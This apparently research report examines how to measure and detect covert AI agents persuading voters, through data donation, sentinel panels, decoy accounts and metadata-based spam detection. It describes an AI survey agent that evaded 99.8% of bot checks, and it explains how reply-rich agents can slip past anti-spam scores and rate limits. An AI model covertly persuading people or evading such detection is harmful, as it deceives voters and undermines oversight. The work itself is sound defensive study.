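*WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) presents the main tool for WhatsApp, which was built for research in India and Brazil. The *Value Faces* study (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) accepted chats from five messaging services, and *Data Donation on Social Media* (Garimella, 2025) describes tools for other platforms.

| Channel | How donors provided the data | What researchers received |
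|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp (WhatsApp Explorer) | Linked their account by scanning a code | Larger groups only |
| WhatsApp, iMessage, Discord, Slack, Snapchat | Exported individual chats | One-to-one and group chats |
| Facebook, Telegram | Logged in and chose from a list | Lists of pages, groups and channels, but no direct messages |
| Instagram | Browsed through a research app | Posts in the home feed |
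| ChatGPT | Exported the account's history | Conversations still in the account, with times and the model used |
| Character.AI | Used a browser extension | Chats the donor chose |

Koo and colleagues showed that people can donate private chats, though their 79 chat logs came from only 18 people. They found no existing tool for exporting chats from Discord, Slack or Snapchat, so they wrote a browser extension for all three. The donor's browser read the file, showed a preview, and sent nothing until the donor confirmed. The study examined how people present themselves in different relationships, so it did not test whether someone would donate a chat with a stranger who had misled them.

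None of these studies was designed to collect ordinary SMS texts, which the Wisconsin campaign used. Apple's Messages app stores them with iMessages, so a similar export might work on iPhones, but Android phones would need a different tool.

Direct messages on social media are also a gap. Garimella asked Facebook and Telegram donors only for lists of pages, groups and channels, because the aim was to look up public posts they might have seen. Platforms' own exports often omit data that researchers need. Facebook's, for example, leaves out the ID numbers of pages and groups. If an export left out the ID of the account that sent a direct message, it would be hard to tell whether two donors had talked to the same account.

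Recruiting donors can be cheap. Garimella spent about $2,500 to recruit 1,336 Facebook users and under $2,000 each on the Telegram and YouTube collections, paying participants an average of $30 an hour. Building and maintaining the software takes more resources. The Facebook tool stopped working after the platform changed, and Garimella judged it impractical to repair.

### WhatsApp groups without the private chats

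Donating data through WhatsApp Explorer normally involves a visit from an interviewer, because many people in India and Brazil don't have the second screen they would need to donate alone. The donor scans a code with their phone to link their WhatsApp account to the tool, just as they would to link it to a computer. The interviewer's tablet then shows a list of eligible groups, and the donor unticks any they want to keep private. The tool collects messages from the two months before the visit and, if the donor agrees, the two months after it. It removes names, phone numbers and email addresses during the upload rather than on the phone.

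The largest collection made with this tool comes from the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) reports that 3,500 users donated nearly 5.2 million messages from 5,953 groups. Survey teams visited randomly chosen villages and recruited people until they had filled quotas for age, caste and religion. Only groups with more than five participants were eligible, and the median group had 104 members.

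This rule excludes the one-to-one chats in which an AI agent would talk to people. In earlier pilots of WhatsApp Explorer, donors had an average of 140 one-to-one chats in India and 171 in Brazil. The tool did not let them donate any of these, partly because the other person in the chat had not consented.

The analysis also depends on the same message being sent many times. Liu and colleagues traced copies of messages from group to group and had a fact-checker label about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times. Neither method would work for replies that an agent writes for one person.

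### Whole ChatGPT histories

Donating a chatbot history raises fewer of these problems because usually no one else is in the conversation. Karnam and colleagues collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people, from December 2022 to January 2026. They paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for extras such as uploaded files. Participants came from Prolific, a recruitment website for paid studies, and needed at least 100 conversations, which excluded light users.

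Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected more conversations (202,590) from more users (1,252). They recruited through Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks, and based payments on the local minimum wage. Two-thirds of the donors were men, and the median donor had 60 conversations. The researchers say their results describe these users, not the populations of the four countries.

Researchers can also study public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, which came from a free chatbot whose users agreed in advance to have their conversations collected and released. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses several such collections to study political conversations, but cautions that none is a random sample of how people use AI. The collections also contain little about most individuals. Nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation, while the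 donors to Karnam and colleagues averaged 461 over about two years. If an assistant mentioned the same brand or politician to someone every few weeks, only a long history of that person's conversations would reveal it.

These histories also show how people respond. Karnam and colleagues used an AI model to label whether ChatGPT had suggested a direction for the conversation and whether the user followed it. Users followed a suggestion in 18% of exchanges and ignored a suggestion in 25%. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period. Researchers could use the same method to count how often users take up a recommended product or argument, although accepting an offer to continue is not the same as changing one's mind.

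### Who agrees to donate

People's willingness to donate data varies greatly with what researchers ask for. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives, then asked whether they would donate that chat to train an open-source AI model. Almost everyone agreed. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that people were much less willing to give up private histories in an earlier data collection that their study drew on.

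| Study | Records requested | People asked | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildemann and Ambach | Chat just held with the researchers' bot | 205 Swiss residents | 92% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT history | 2,884 eligible Prolific workers | 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI chats | 1,131 survey participants | 21% |
| Garimella and Chauchard | WhatsApp groups (promise only) | 1,425 people in two parts of Brazil | 18% and 25% |
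| Garimella and Chauchard | WhatsApp groups | Random sample in one Indian district | Under 15% |

Wildemann and Ambach also tested whether a clearer label or more control over the data would increase donations. Neither made a detectable difference, but more than nine in ten people agreed, which left little room for improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence about how to persuade someone to share years of private messages.

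In India, more than half of the people contacted had no smartphone or internet data, or barely used WhatsApp, so the donation rate among those who could have donated was more than twice the overall rate. Random sampling was still so expensive that Garimella and Chauchard switched to quotas and had many local interviewers each recruit a few people near the interviewer's home.

A low donation rate does not by itself bias an estimate of a campaign's reach. What matters is whether the people the campaign reached donate as often as everyone else. When reach is small,

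share found among donors ≈ true share × (donation rate of people reached ÷ donation rate of others)

Suppose a campaign talked with 2% of a population. If 10% of those people donate their data and 20% of everyone else does, only about 1% of donors will have talked with the campaign. If both groups donate at 10%, the share among donors will on average be the correct 2%, even though nine in ten people refused.

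### Correcting for selection

In the Character.AI study, for example, donors differed from non-donors. Zhang and colleagues paid 1,131 users $4 each to take a survey and offered them another $20 for their chats, which 237 provided. Donors had used the site for longer, were more likely to be single, told chatbots more about themselves and reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues write that donors also used the chatbots more intensively, but their table shows that, with the other characteristics held constant, heavier users were less likely to donate.

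To adjust for such differences, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model, named after the economist James Heckman. It combines two equations:

a person donates if a + b × characteristics + u > 0

outcome = c + d × characteristics + v

Researchers can estimate what predicts donation from everyone who took the survey, but they can estimate what predicts the outcome only from donors. If the unmeasured factors that affect donation are correlated with those that affect the outcome, the donors' outcomes are misleading. Trusting people, for instance, might be both more willing to donate and easier to persuade.

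The model looks for this correlation by comparing likely and unlikely donors. Somebody who seemed unlikely to donate but did so anyway probably had a strong unmeasured reason, meaning a high u. If the outcomes of such people differ from what their characteristics would predict, the model attributes the difference to selection and removes it. It does this by adding an extra term to the second equation,

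λ = φ(s) ÷ Φ(s)

where s is the person's predicted score from the first equation, and φ and Φ are the height of the standard bell curve at s and the area under it to the left of s. For somebody with an 80% chance of donating, λ is 0.35. For somebody with a 20% chance, it is 1.4.

The correction is most credible when something affects whether people donate but has no direct effect on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues predicted donation from time on the site, gender, age and relationship status, and all four also appear in their equation for well-being. Their correction therefore relies heavily on the assumption that u and v follow a bell curve. A study of campaigns could do better by randomly offering some people $10 and others $30 to donate. The amount would affect who donates, but it couldn't affect whether a campaign had contacted them the month before.

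Sehgal and colleagues found much less selection. They wanted to know how often Prolific workers use ChatGPT to answer surveys. 767 people had already donated their ChatGPT histories, and when the researchers asked them for their Prolific work records, 425 provided them. The researchers had chat histories for all 767, so they could compare people who provided work records with those who didn't. Both groups had a median of about one ChatGPT conversation every four days, and their demographics were similar.

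This is reassuring about the second request, but the comparison includes only people who had agreed to the first. It excludes the other 2,117 eligible people, who did not both complete the earlier study and donate a ChatGPT history. The second request was also for work records, which most people would probably find less sensitive than their chats.

### Why persuaded people may be missing

Neither study settles whether donation would give a fair picture of covert persuasion, because in such cases the content of a chat can determine whether anyone donates it. A person who discovers that an online friend was a program may be ashamed and delete the conversation. Someone who still trusts the friend may keep the chat private, as they would one with their sister. These two people could match a willing donor in age, gender and phone use, so adjusting for those characteristics would not correct for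 the missing chats. A campaign could also use an app's disappearing-messages setting to erase its messages.

Selection could also work in the other direction. People who noticed a manipulative account and resented it may be eager to donate, especially if the invitation mentions manipulation. A neutral invitation to a study of everyday messaging would reduce this problem.

Estimates from donated data can be far off when most people refuse to donate. Suppose 25% of a sample donate and 2% of the donors had a conversation with a covert agent. The share in the whole sample could be as low as 0.5%, if none of the non-donors had one, or as high as 75.5%, if all of them did. The upper figure is absurd, but ruling out less extreme figures requires information or an assumption about the people who didn't donate.

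Researchers could get some of that information by asking everyone for a list of their chats with dates and message counts but no content. The list would show, for example, that a donor had left out a long, recent chat with an unsaved number. WhatsApp Explorer's survey already does something similar by asking donors about some of the groups they excluded. But a list can't show deleted chats.

### Reconstructing a campaign afterwards

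Donation is most useful for studying a covert campaign once somebody has found a first clue, such as a phone number from a tipline. Researchers can then recruit people in the targeted area and search their donated records for it. They could find recipients who never suspected anything, and they would see the whole conversation.

Wisconsin has about 4.7 million adults. If 1,000 of them, chosen at random, donated their complete text histories, about 250 would have the campaign's opening message, based on the higher count of people texted. Researchers could then estimate the number of people contacted to within about 11%. But only four or five of the donors would have had a conversation with the agent. If researchers found five, the number of people statewide who had one could plausibly be anywhere from about 8,000 to 55,000.

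Researchers also need to decide in advance whether they may want to contact donors again. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes a ChatGPT study whose researchers kept no link between donors and their histories. This protected the donors but prevented the researchers from deleting a history on request. Without that link, an investigator would also be unable to ask a donor how a suspicious conversation had begun.

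### Auditing a slanted chatbot

Donation is better suited to checking whether a chatbot slants its answers. Many users ask about the same subjects, and each has a record of what the chatbot told them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used health conversations donated by the four-country panel to assess the safety of ChatGPT's answers. A political audit could similarly collect conversations about a candidate or policy and check whether the answers favoured one side. Because ChatGPT exports record the time and the model, researchers could also see whether the answers changed on a particular date or with a new version.

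The alternative is to question the chatbot with invented users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which, within each topic, only the user's stated views differed. Scripting makes it much easier to tell what changed the answers, but it can't show what real people ask or how often they get a slanted reply. Donated histories can show both, and a company could not have recognized the conversations as a test because they took place before anyone requested them. The two methods work well together because researchers can look for a pattern in donated conversations and then use scripts to find out what produces it.

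An audit of one chatbot covers only part of what people hear from AI. Sehgal and colleagues analysed the work records of ChatGPT users, 76.5% of whom also used another chatbot more than once a month, but the study had no histories from those other chatbots. Researchers can ask participants for other data too. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 212 Indian participants donated their Google and YouTube histories as well as their ChatGPT conversations. Such records could show whether people looked elsewhere after getting a slanted answer, but not whether the chatbot's developer had intended the slant.

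### Too slow for a warning

Data donation is too slow for warning voters while a campaign is running. The Wisconsin texting lasted less than three weeks. Karnam and colleagues collected donated histories over about six months, and the Uttar Pradesh collection covers about nine. Even when the software is ready, researchers have to recruit people and wait for their files, and Garimella reports that a Google export can take from a few minutes to several days. With WhatsApp Explorer, staff must also check the anonymized material by hand before anyone analyses it. The tool can download new messages every night for two months after a donor signs up, but researchers could use it to catch a campaign in progress only if donors had joined before the campaign began.

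## Sentinel panels and decoy accounts

A sentinel panel is a standing sample of consenting people whose incoming messages researchers watch continuously for signs of a campaign. Because the members join in advance, researchers can detect a campaign while it is still running. Data donation is usually too slow for this. The approach is modeled on disease surveillance, in which a fixed group of clinics reports each week how many patients it saw and how many had flu-like symptoms. If the share with symptoms rises from 3% one week to 5% the next, flu is probably spreading, since the same clinics counted in the same way both times. A rise in reports to a tipline is weaker evidence, because it can happen just because somebody advertised the tipline.

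Suppose 3,000 randomly chosen American adults let researchers watch their messages, and 12 of them have a conversation with a covert AI agent during October. That is 0.4% of the panel, which suggests that about 1.1 million of the country's roughly 267 million adults had such a conversation, with a plausible range of 550,000 to 1.9 million. If no panelist had one, the share of all adults who did was probably below 0.1%.

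Nobody has published results from a panel that measures private AI persuasion. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues described the gap in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2017), before chatbots widened it. Companies such as Nielsen had long run representative studies of what people watched and read, but there were no similar studies of personalized digital media, which each person experienced differently and in private. Several research systems now do part of this measurement.

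### The nearest working systems

The closest example of a sentinel panel is SIREN, which collects messages from people's phones. *The Public Sphere in Private Spaces* used it to gather 88,606 messages from 349 American adults during the 2024 presidential election. About half of the participants (48.1%) had what the study calls elite political communication, as distinct from political talk with people they knew. In Verasight's *Most Americans contacted by campaigns were reached by text or email*, a survey of 1,000 adults that October, 52.7% reported such contact. The two figures cover different channels, but their similarity suggests that a panel can pick up ordinary campaign messages about as often as people say they get them. The SIREN study covered political messages in general, not AI agents.

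Screenomics uses an app that photographs the phone's screen every five seconds while it is on, whichever app is open. For *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million screenshots from 145 adults over a year. Their software scored the emotional tone of each screenshot, but the screenshots would also show the text of any conversation the person read. A screenshot captures a message after the phone has decrypted it and, unlike data donation, preserves it even if somebody later deletes the chat.

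The method is expensive. *Person-Specific Analyses of Smartphone Use and Mental Health* (Cerit, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes payments of $15 a fortnight, or up to $390 a year. At that rate, a panel of 3,000 people would cost up to $1.17 million a year and produce around 2.3 billion screenshots for software to read. A short study costs far less. PsyPost's *Most political content on smartphones appears in brief fleeting bursts* describes one that paid 115 people $30 each for two weeks. Researchers no longer have to write the software themselves, because Stanford University's *What your phone knows could help scientists understand your health* (2026) announced a free version, and *Building Deep Data through Screens* presents another from Princeton.

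An app can also search a phone's screen and report only what it finds. *Digital News Consumption* (Aridor, Dekel and colleagues, 2026) used data from a screen-time app that looked for more than 500 election words and politicians' names every three seconds. It recorded the word, the time and the app on screen, but not the surrounding text. According to Kellogg Insight's *Political news not in my feed*, the data covered an average of 1,170 people a day. The median person saw election terms for about 21 seconds a day, much less than the experts surveyed for the paper had expected.

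A sentinel panel could use this method to count how often a little-known judge's name appears in people's text messages. Most of each conversation would stay on the phone, but the method would miss many relevant messages. At least one of the search words appeared in 87–88% of 250-word passages from election articles, and one would appear less often in 25-word texts. Messages from an agent still chatting about football would contain none. The method also works only on Android phones, which about 40% of Americans use, because Apple doesn't give outside developers the same access.

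Northeastern University's National Internet Observatory has more participants but collects less of their private messaging. Stening's *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project* reports a $15.7 million grant and a goal of recruiting tens of thousands of volunteers. The Observatory's *For Researchers* reports about 10,000 participants since November 2022, of whom 2,000–3,000 are active. The Observatory's browser extension records the sites participants visit and copies some of the pages. Researchers can also apply to study participants' conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026). The Observatory is therefore well suited to watching for a slanted chatbot, since its data could show the chatbot's answers to many users changing in the same week.

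The datasets listed there do not include text messages. According to the National Internet Observatory's *Privacy and Data Use Policy*, the phone app records which apps people open and for how long, along with some content, such as text containing particular keywords. Commercial tracking panels can record even less. YouGov's panel, as *Exposed (2025)* describes it, records which web domains people visit, so it could show that someone opened a chatbot's site but not what the chatbot told them.

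Panel members also drop out. In *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*, Quintana Mathé puts the Observatory's average cost at about $50 per participant and its dropout at roughly 21% a month. At that rate, fewer than 750 of 3,000 members would remain after six months, and keeping the panel at full size would require recruiting about 630 people every month. The German phone study in *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults* allowed for a monthly loss of 7–18.5%, which would leave about 430 of 800 people after six months.

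Better pay may help. The National Internet Observatory offers new members $10 for using one of its apps for 30 days, about a third of what Screenomics pays for the same period. Kelly and colleagues studied 145 people, who completed an average of 24 fortnightly surveys, or nearly a year's worth. But all of them had completed at least 15, so the analysis may have left out people who quit early.

### How large a panel has to be

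If a campaign reaches a share p of the population, each randomly chosen panelist has a chance of 1 − p of not being reached. For a panel of n people,

chance of missing the campaign = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a campaign reaches a fraction p of a population, the chance that a random panel of n people includes nobody it reached is about (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the panel has about a 95% chance of including at least one person whom the campaign reached. When p is small, a 95% chance requires a panel of about 3 ÷ p people.

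| Panel | People | What it records | Chance of including someone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | 145 | Screenshots from all apps | 14% |
| *The Public Sphere in Private Spaces* | 349 | Personal messages | 29% |
| Aridor and colleagues | 1,170 a day | Chosen keywords in all apps | 69% |
| National Internet Observatory | 2,000–3,000 | Mainly web browsing, including some chatbot conversations | 86–95% |

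*For a campaign that reaches 0.1% of adults, if each panel were a random sample.*

In this table, the panels that record the most about private messages are the smallest. The Observatory's 86–95% applies only to a campaign in a channel it records, and its chance of recording a text-message conversation is far lower.

A panel can include someone whom a campaign reached and still miss the contact. The phone may be off, the panelist may have paused the recording, or the software may misclassify the agent as a friend. If researchers recognize a share r of the contacts, the rule becomes n ≈ 3 ÷ (p × r). If they recognize only a tenth, they need 30,000 panelists for a 95% chance of recognizing at least one contact, and paying them at Screenomics rates would cost $11.7 million a year. Raising recognition to 20% would halve the panel, so better software could save millions of dollars. The software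 would also have to raise few false alarms, which is difficult when campaign conversations are rare.

One recognized conversation may not reveal a campaign, because researchers often need a second to compare it with. If each panel member has a 0.1% chance of being contacted, the panel needs about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of at least one contact and about 4,750 for at least two, even if members recognize every contact.

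### Would a panel have found the Wisconsin campaign?

If each of the 21,316 conversations in the higher count was with a different person, the campaign talked with 0.45% of Wisconsin's 4.7 million adults. A panel would need about 660 randomly chosen adults from the state to have a 95% chance of including at least one person the campaign talked with. With the lower count of about 10,000, it would need about 1,400.

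A national panel of 3,000 would have only about 53 members in Wisconsin. It would have a 21% chance of including at least one of the 21,316 conversations, or 11% with the lower count. Even if none of the 53 members had a conversation, the campaign could have talked with up to about 260,000 people in the state. A national panel that didn't oversample any state would need about 37,500 people to have 660 members in Wisconsin.

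Finding the opening text would be far easier. The campaign texted about a quarter of the state's adults, so about 13 of the 53 panelists would be expected to have received it, and the chance that none did would be less than one in a million. The message that WPR quoted described its sender as a virtual assistant, so researchers could have recognized it as AI without seeing a reply. The panel would probably have missed a covert campaign with the same number of conversations but no standard opening text.

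### Putting panelists where the targets are

Researchers can improve these odds by stratifying the panel, which means dividing the population into groups and recruiting more people from the groups a campaign is likely to target. All the Wisconsin conversations came from people the campaign had texted. The conversation rate in that group was 1.8%, so about 163 panelists from it would give the same chance of catching a conversation as 660 chosen at random. If all 53 Wisconsin members of a national panel came from that group, the chance would rise from 21% to 62%.

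Outsiders don't have the campaign's list, but they can make a reasonable guess about who is on it. Competitive elections have known dates and places. Researchers could also, with permission, look panelists up in the voter files that campaigns buy, to check whether their phone numbers are listed and how often they vote. A panelist whose number is missing is a poor sentinel for a campaign that relies on those files, however typical that person is in other ways.

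A stratified panel must correct for its own design when it estimates reach:

estimated number reached = sum over groups of (group's population × share of its panelists reached)

Suppose a panel of 3,000 has 660 members in Wisconsin, three of them converse with an agent, and nobody elsewhere does. The estimate for Wisconsin is 4.7 million × 3 ÷ 660, or about 21,000 people. If researchers didn't correct for oversampling Wisconsin and applied 3 ÷ 3,000 to the whole country, they would report 267,000. Concentrating on one state also leaves fewer panelists for the rest. A panel with 660 members in every state would need 33,000 people.

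The misleading texts sent to young people in Wisconsin in October 2024 show why age matters as well. A panel with 300 young adults in the state could have estimated how many people received the texts, which The Daily Cardinal could not report. If six panelists had received one, the estimated share would have been about 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

The Observatory has the opposite problem with older people. According to the slides by Quintana Mathé, only 7% of its active participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% of the population. If a campaign reached 0.5% of older Americans, a panel of 3,000 with the right age mix would include 660 older people and have a 96% chance of including at least one person the campaign reached. With the Observatory's mix, the panel would include 210 older people, and the chance would fall to 65%. Weighting older members more heavily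 would correct an estimated rate on average, but it would not recover a contact that the panel missed.

Volunteers can also differ from targets in ways that a census doesn't record. The Observatory's participants lean liberal, and many are professional survey takers. Aridor and colleagues adjusted their data for age, gender and state, and compared their users' phone habits with those of a representative sample. The results held up well for news consumption. But people who rarely join studies may also be the lonely or trusting people whom a covert agent looks for, and a panel could lack them even if its screen time matched that of a representative sample.

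### Panelists who know someone is watching

Panelists may behave differently because they know researchers can see their screens. *ScreenLife Capture (2023)* recorded the phone screens of 20 college students for two weeks and then interviewed them. The students generally felt slight discomfort that faded after a few days, and described slight changes in their behaviour. They stopped the recording for activity they considered extremely private.

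Such changes affect the count of conversations but not the count of opening texts, because a conversation requires the panelist to reply. If watched panelists replied half as often as other people, the estimated number of conversations would be half the true number, and the 660-person Wisconsin panel's chance of recording at least one would fall from 95% to 78%. Researchers could discard the first week or two of recordings, when discomfort is greatest, but that wouldn't help if people remained more cautious with strangers for months.

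Pausing is harder to deal with. The Stanford University app has a conspicuous pause button for occasions such as a private text chat, and the National Internet Observatory's *FAQ* says its browser extension records nothing in private windows. These protections are sensible, but someone who believes an AI agent is a new friend would have good reason to pause while talking to it. Researchers should at least record when people pause and for how long, so that a member who begins pausing for an hour every evening counts as partly unobserved rather than as someone no campaign had reached.

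Collecting less data might make people more willing to take part. Schaffner, Brohn and colleagues (2024), in *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data*, built an iPhone app that took only links, dates and message counts from chats that users exported to it. Ten people tried it. Respondents to a separate survey of 334 WhatsApp users preferred methods that limited collection in this way. Researchers running a panel with such data could see, for example, that a member had exchanged 400 messages with a new contact in two weeks. They could then ask the member about that contact, though asking might change the rest of the conversation.

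### Fake panelists

A panel that pays people to join must also verify that its members are human. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes a 2025 study by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an AI agent to answer online surveys. The agent evaded 99.8% of 6,000 attempts to detect automated responses. Westwood warned that someone could instruct such an agent to distort a poll's results.

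The study shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how often people use one. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that AI-assisted submissions on Prolific were rare and concentrated among few people. Faking a phone is also harder than faking a survey response, because the phone needs a working number and months of believable activity. But being paid $390 a year might make it worthwhile for someone with a rack of old phones, and a political organization might do it for reasons other than money.

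Fake members who never report anything do limited damage. If a fifth of a 3,000-person panel were fake, its chance of including someone contacted by a campaign that reached 0.1% of people would fall only from 95% to 91%, and its estimates of reach would be a fifth too low. Fake members who invent contacts do much more damage. Three invented conversations in the same panel would suggest that a campaign had reached 267,000 adults, and a candidate could use them to accuse a rival.

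Researchers can make it harder to fill a panel with fake members by choosing addresses at random and inviting people by post, instead of accepting volunteers. They could also call new members and check their names and phone numbers against voter records. An interviewer could ask a random subset of members the questions from the panel's attitude surveys and compare their answers with those given online. As with tips, researchers should look for independent evidence before announcing a campaign.

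### What decoy accounts catch

A decoy account is a phone number or online profile that researchers run to see who contacts it. It gives them the whole conversation without exposing a panelist's other messages. The close equivalent in network security is a monitor on unassigned internet addresses. *Zero Botnets (2022)* notes that such monitors receive mostly adversarial traffic, since ordinary users have no reason to contact an unused address. A phone number that nobody has given out is similar, except that it may also receive wrong numbers and messages meant for its previous owner.

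Decoys should work best against senders who don't check whom they are contacting, such as an operation that texts numbers in sequence or a network of fake accounts that greets anyone whose profile mentions a certain town. If the Wisconsin campaign had picked phone numbers at random and texted a quarter of them, 11 decoys together would have had a 95% chance of getting at least one message.

But the campaign texted voters it had identified as undecided, and an invented person isn't on such a list, so even eleven thousand decoys might have received nothing. This is the method's main weakness for studying political campaigns, because a voter file is valuable mainly for choosing whom to contact. Decoys also can't measure reach, because they aren't a sample of any population. If 3 of 100 decoys receive a message, researchers can't infer what share of voters received it.

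Researchers could try to get decoys onto the lists. The most direct way, registering an invented voter, is illegal. They could give a decoy's number to a candidate's mailing list, but the campaign would probably treat it as a supporter to ask for money. Recycled phone numbers are more promising. Phone companies reassign old numbers and voter files go out of date, so a number that once belonged to a Wisconsin voter may keep getting texts meant for that person. It may also get that person's appointment reminders and login codes, which researchers would have no right to read.

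A better solution is to recruit real voters already on the lists. These volunteers could pass messages from unknown political senders to researchers, who would write the replies. Because a quarter of Wisconsin adults received the opening text, 11 randomly chosen volunteers would give a 95% chance of at least one conversation with the agent. The same chance would require 660 panelists who behaved as usual. Researchers would have to exclude the volunteers' conversations from any estimate of reach, because the researchers' own replies caused them.

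A single opening text might let researchers study an agent for weeks. In KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, Thomas Carroll of Convos says anyone his company texts can reply at any time during the campaign and get an immediate answer. Researchers could pose as a worried parent and as a retired police officer, ask the agent the same question, and compare the answers. This would show how the agent tailors its arguments, but not how often real voters prompt those arguments.

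### Whom a decoy deceives

A decoy works by deceiving the sender. If the sender is a program, the decoy may not fool anyone at first, but researchers can't count on this because campaign staff could take over the conversation. A fake profile on a social network can also deceive bystanders, such as a neighbour who accepts its friend request and starts to confide in it. This becomes more likely as researchers make the profile more convincing.

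Decoys also cost campaigns money and distort what they learn from voters. At $4 to $8 per conversation, a dozen decoy chats would cost the Wisconsin group less than $100, which is easy to justify if the campaign may be deceptive. Thousands would use a noticeable part of an $84,000 budget and mislead the group about voters' concerns. When researchers reply from a real volunteer's number, their answers may also end up in that person's voter file, so researchers should explain this before the volunteer agrees.

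The researchers who ran AI accounts on r/changemyview also used false identities, but their accounts approached real people and tried to change their minds. A decoy that waits for contact and never argues for anything imposes much less on others. An ethics board could reasonably approve one that used an invented name, replied only to suspected campaign accounts, and deleted messages from anyone else. Long conversations need a stronger justification, because if the other party is human, weeks of invented confidences could hurt them.

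## What messaging services and phone carriers can see in metadata

A panel shows researchers the messages of a few thousand people, while a messaging service handles the traffic of all its users. On an encrypted app, the service can't read their messages, so it looks for abuse in the metadata. Services developed this kind of analysis to catch spammers, who send many messages and get few replies. It should also work on an AI campaign that texts a million strangers, but an agent that befriends people is harder to detect because they reply.

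Some services have much more metadata than others. The Partnership for Information and Democracy's *Identifying Solutions to Protect Information Integrity on Private Messaging Platforms* (2026) notes that WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption does not cover metadata, and lists Signal as encrypting both metadata and content. Telegram uses end-to-end encryption only for calls and "secret chats", so the company can read most other messages.

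### The signals

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes how the company looks for bulk and automated messaging when someone registers an account, while the account sends messages, and after other people block or report it. The document is old and leaves out details that would help spammers, but it explains the main kinds of signal.

| Stage | What the service can see | What looks suspicious |
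|---|---|---|
| Registration | Phone number, carrier, network, device | A similar number, or the same network, was recently involved in abuse |
| First messages | Account age, number of new contacts, whether they have the sender in their address books | An account five minutes old tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds |
| Conversation | Timing and rough size of messages, share of recipients who reply | The account keeps sending messages without ever appearing to type |
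| Feedback | Blocks and reports | People report the first message they get from an unknown number |

Most of these signals have innocent explanations. A new account that messages dozens of people who don't have its number could be starting a spam attack, or its owner could be telling friends about a new phone. In such cases WhatsApp also considers the account's history, including how suspicious its registration looked.

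Reports can mislead too, because people can coordinate to report someone they want banned. WhatsApp therefore gives more weight to a report about an unknown number's first message. If the reported account did not start the conversation, the company checks whether the people reporting it are working together.

### From signals to a score

WhatsApp combines hundreds of such factors with machine learning and has not published the formula. A simplified version shows the principle:

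odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ …

Each r is the share of abusive accounts that show a signal divided by the share of ordinary accounts that show it. As an invented example, suppose one new account in 1,000 is abusive, and abusive accounts are 20 times as likely as ordinary ones to register in an odd way, 30 times as likely to message dozens of strangers on their first day, and 10 times as likely to use a network with a bad history. If the signals are independent, an account that shows all three has an 86% chance of being abusive. If most of the strangers also write back and keep talking, which might be 20 times as common for ordinary accounts, the chance falls to 23%. Any score that counts replies as a sign of good behaviour will therefore make an agent that is good at getting replies look less likely to be abusive.

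The system may also miss persuasive AI agents because of how it is trained. Engineers give it examples of accounts that WhatsApp has and hasn't banned, and it learns to predict which new accounts will be banned. It can then catch a familiar kind of spammer after a few messages, or before the first. But if WhatsApp has never identified a persuasive AI agent, any agents it missed will be among the examples of normal behaviour. WhatsApp said in 2019 that it wanted faster feedback about the abusive accounts it had missed and the good ones it had wrongly flagged.

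In early 2019 WhatsApp was banning about two million accounts a month, out of 1.5 billion users. Roughly 20% of the bans came at registration, and over 75% involved accounts that nobody had recently reported. WhatsApp now bans "tens of millions of accounts per month", according to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*. Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies* (2026) reports that it banned 5,470,958 accounts in India in April 2026, about 1.35 million (25%) of them before any user had complained. The 2019 share may include accounts with older reports, so the lower Indian share does not show that detection has got worse.

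### Limits on contacting strangers

Services can also limit how many strangers an account contacts, whatever its score. Meta's *Messaging Limits* sets out the rules for companies that use WhatsApp's business platform. A new business can message 250 different people in 24 hours. It can raise the limit to 2,000 by verifying its identity or by sending enough messages that recipients don't object to. Further steps raise the limit to 10,000, then to 100,000, and then remove it. Each of these steps requires good message quality and use of at least half the current limit in the past week.

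WhatsApp's phone number quality rating reflects how recipients have responded over the past seven days. It includes blocks, reports and the reasons people give for blocking, and gives more weight to recent messages, according to AWS's *Understanding phone number quality rating in WhatsApp*. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform policy and spam enforcement* adds that a business with too much negative feedback can lose access to the platform.

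A campaign the size of Wisconsin's would take almost 13 years to contact everyone on its list at 250 people a day, but only 12 days at 100,000 a day. These limits don't apply to replies, which a business can send freely for 24 hours after a user writes to it, according to Insider One's *Messaging Limits for WhatsApp*. An agent could hold any number of conversations as long as the people in them keep writing back.

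WhatsApp has tested a similar rule for individuals. MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025) describes a monthly cap on unanswered messages to strangers. Both rules would restrict a campaign that sends cold messages, since about 98% of the people texted in Wisconsin never answered. They would do much less against a campaign that contacts few people and gets replies from most of them.

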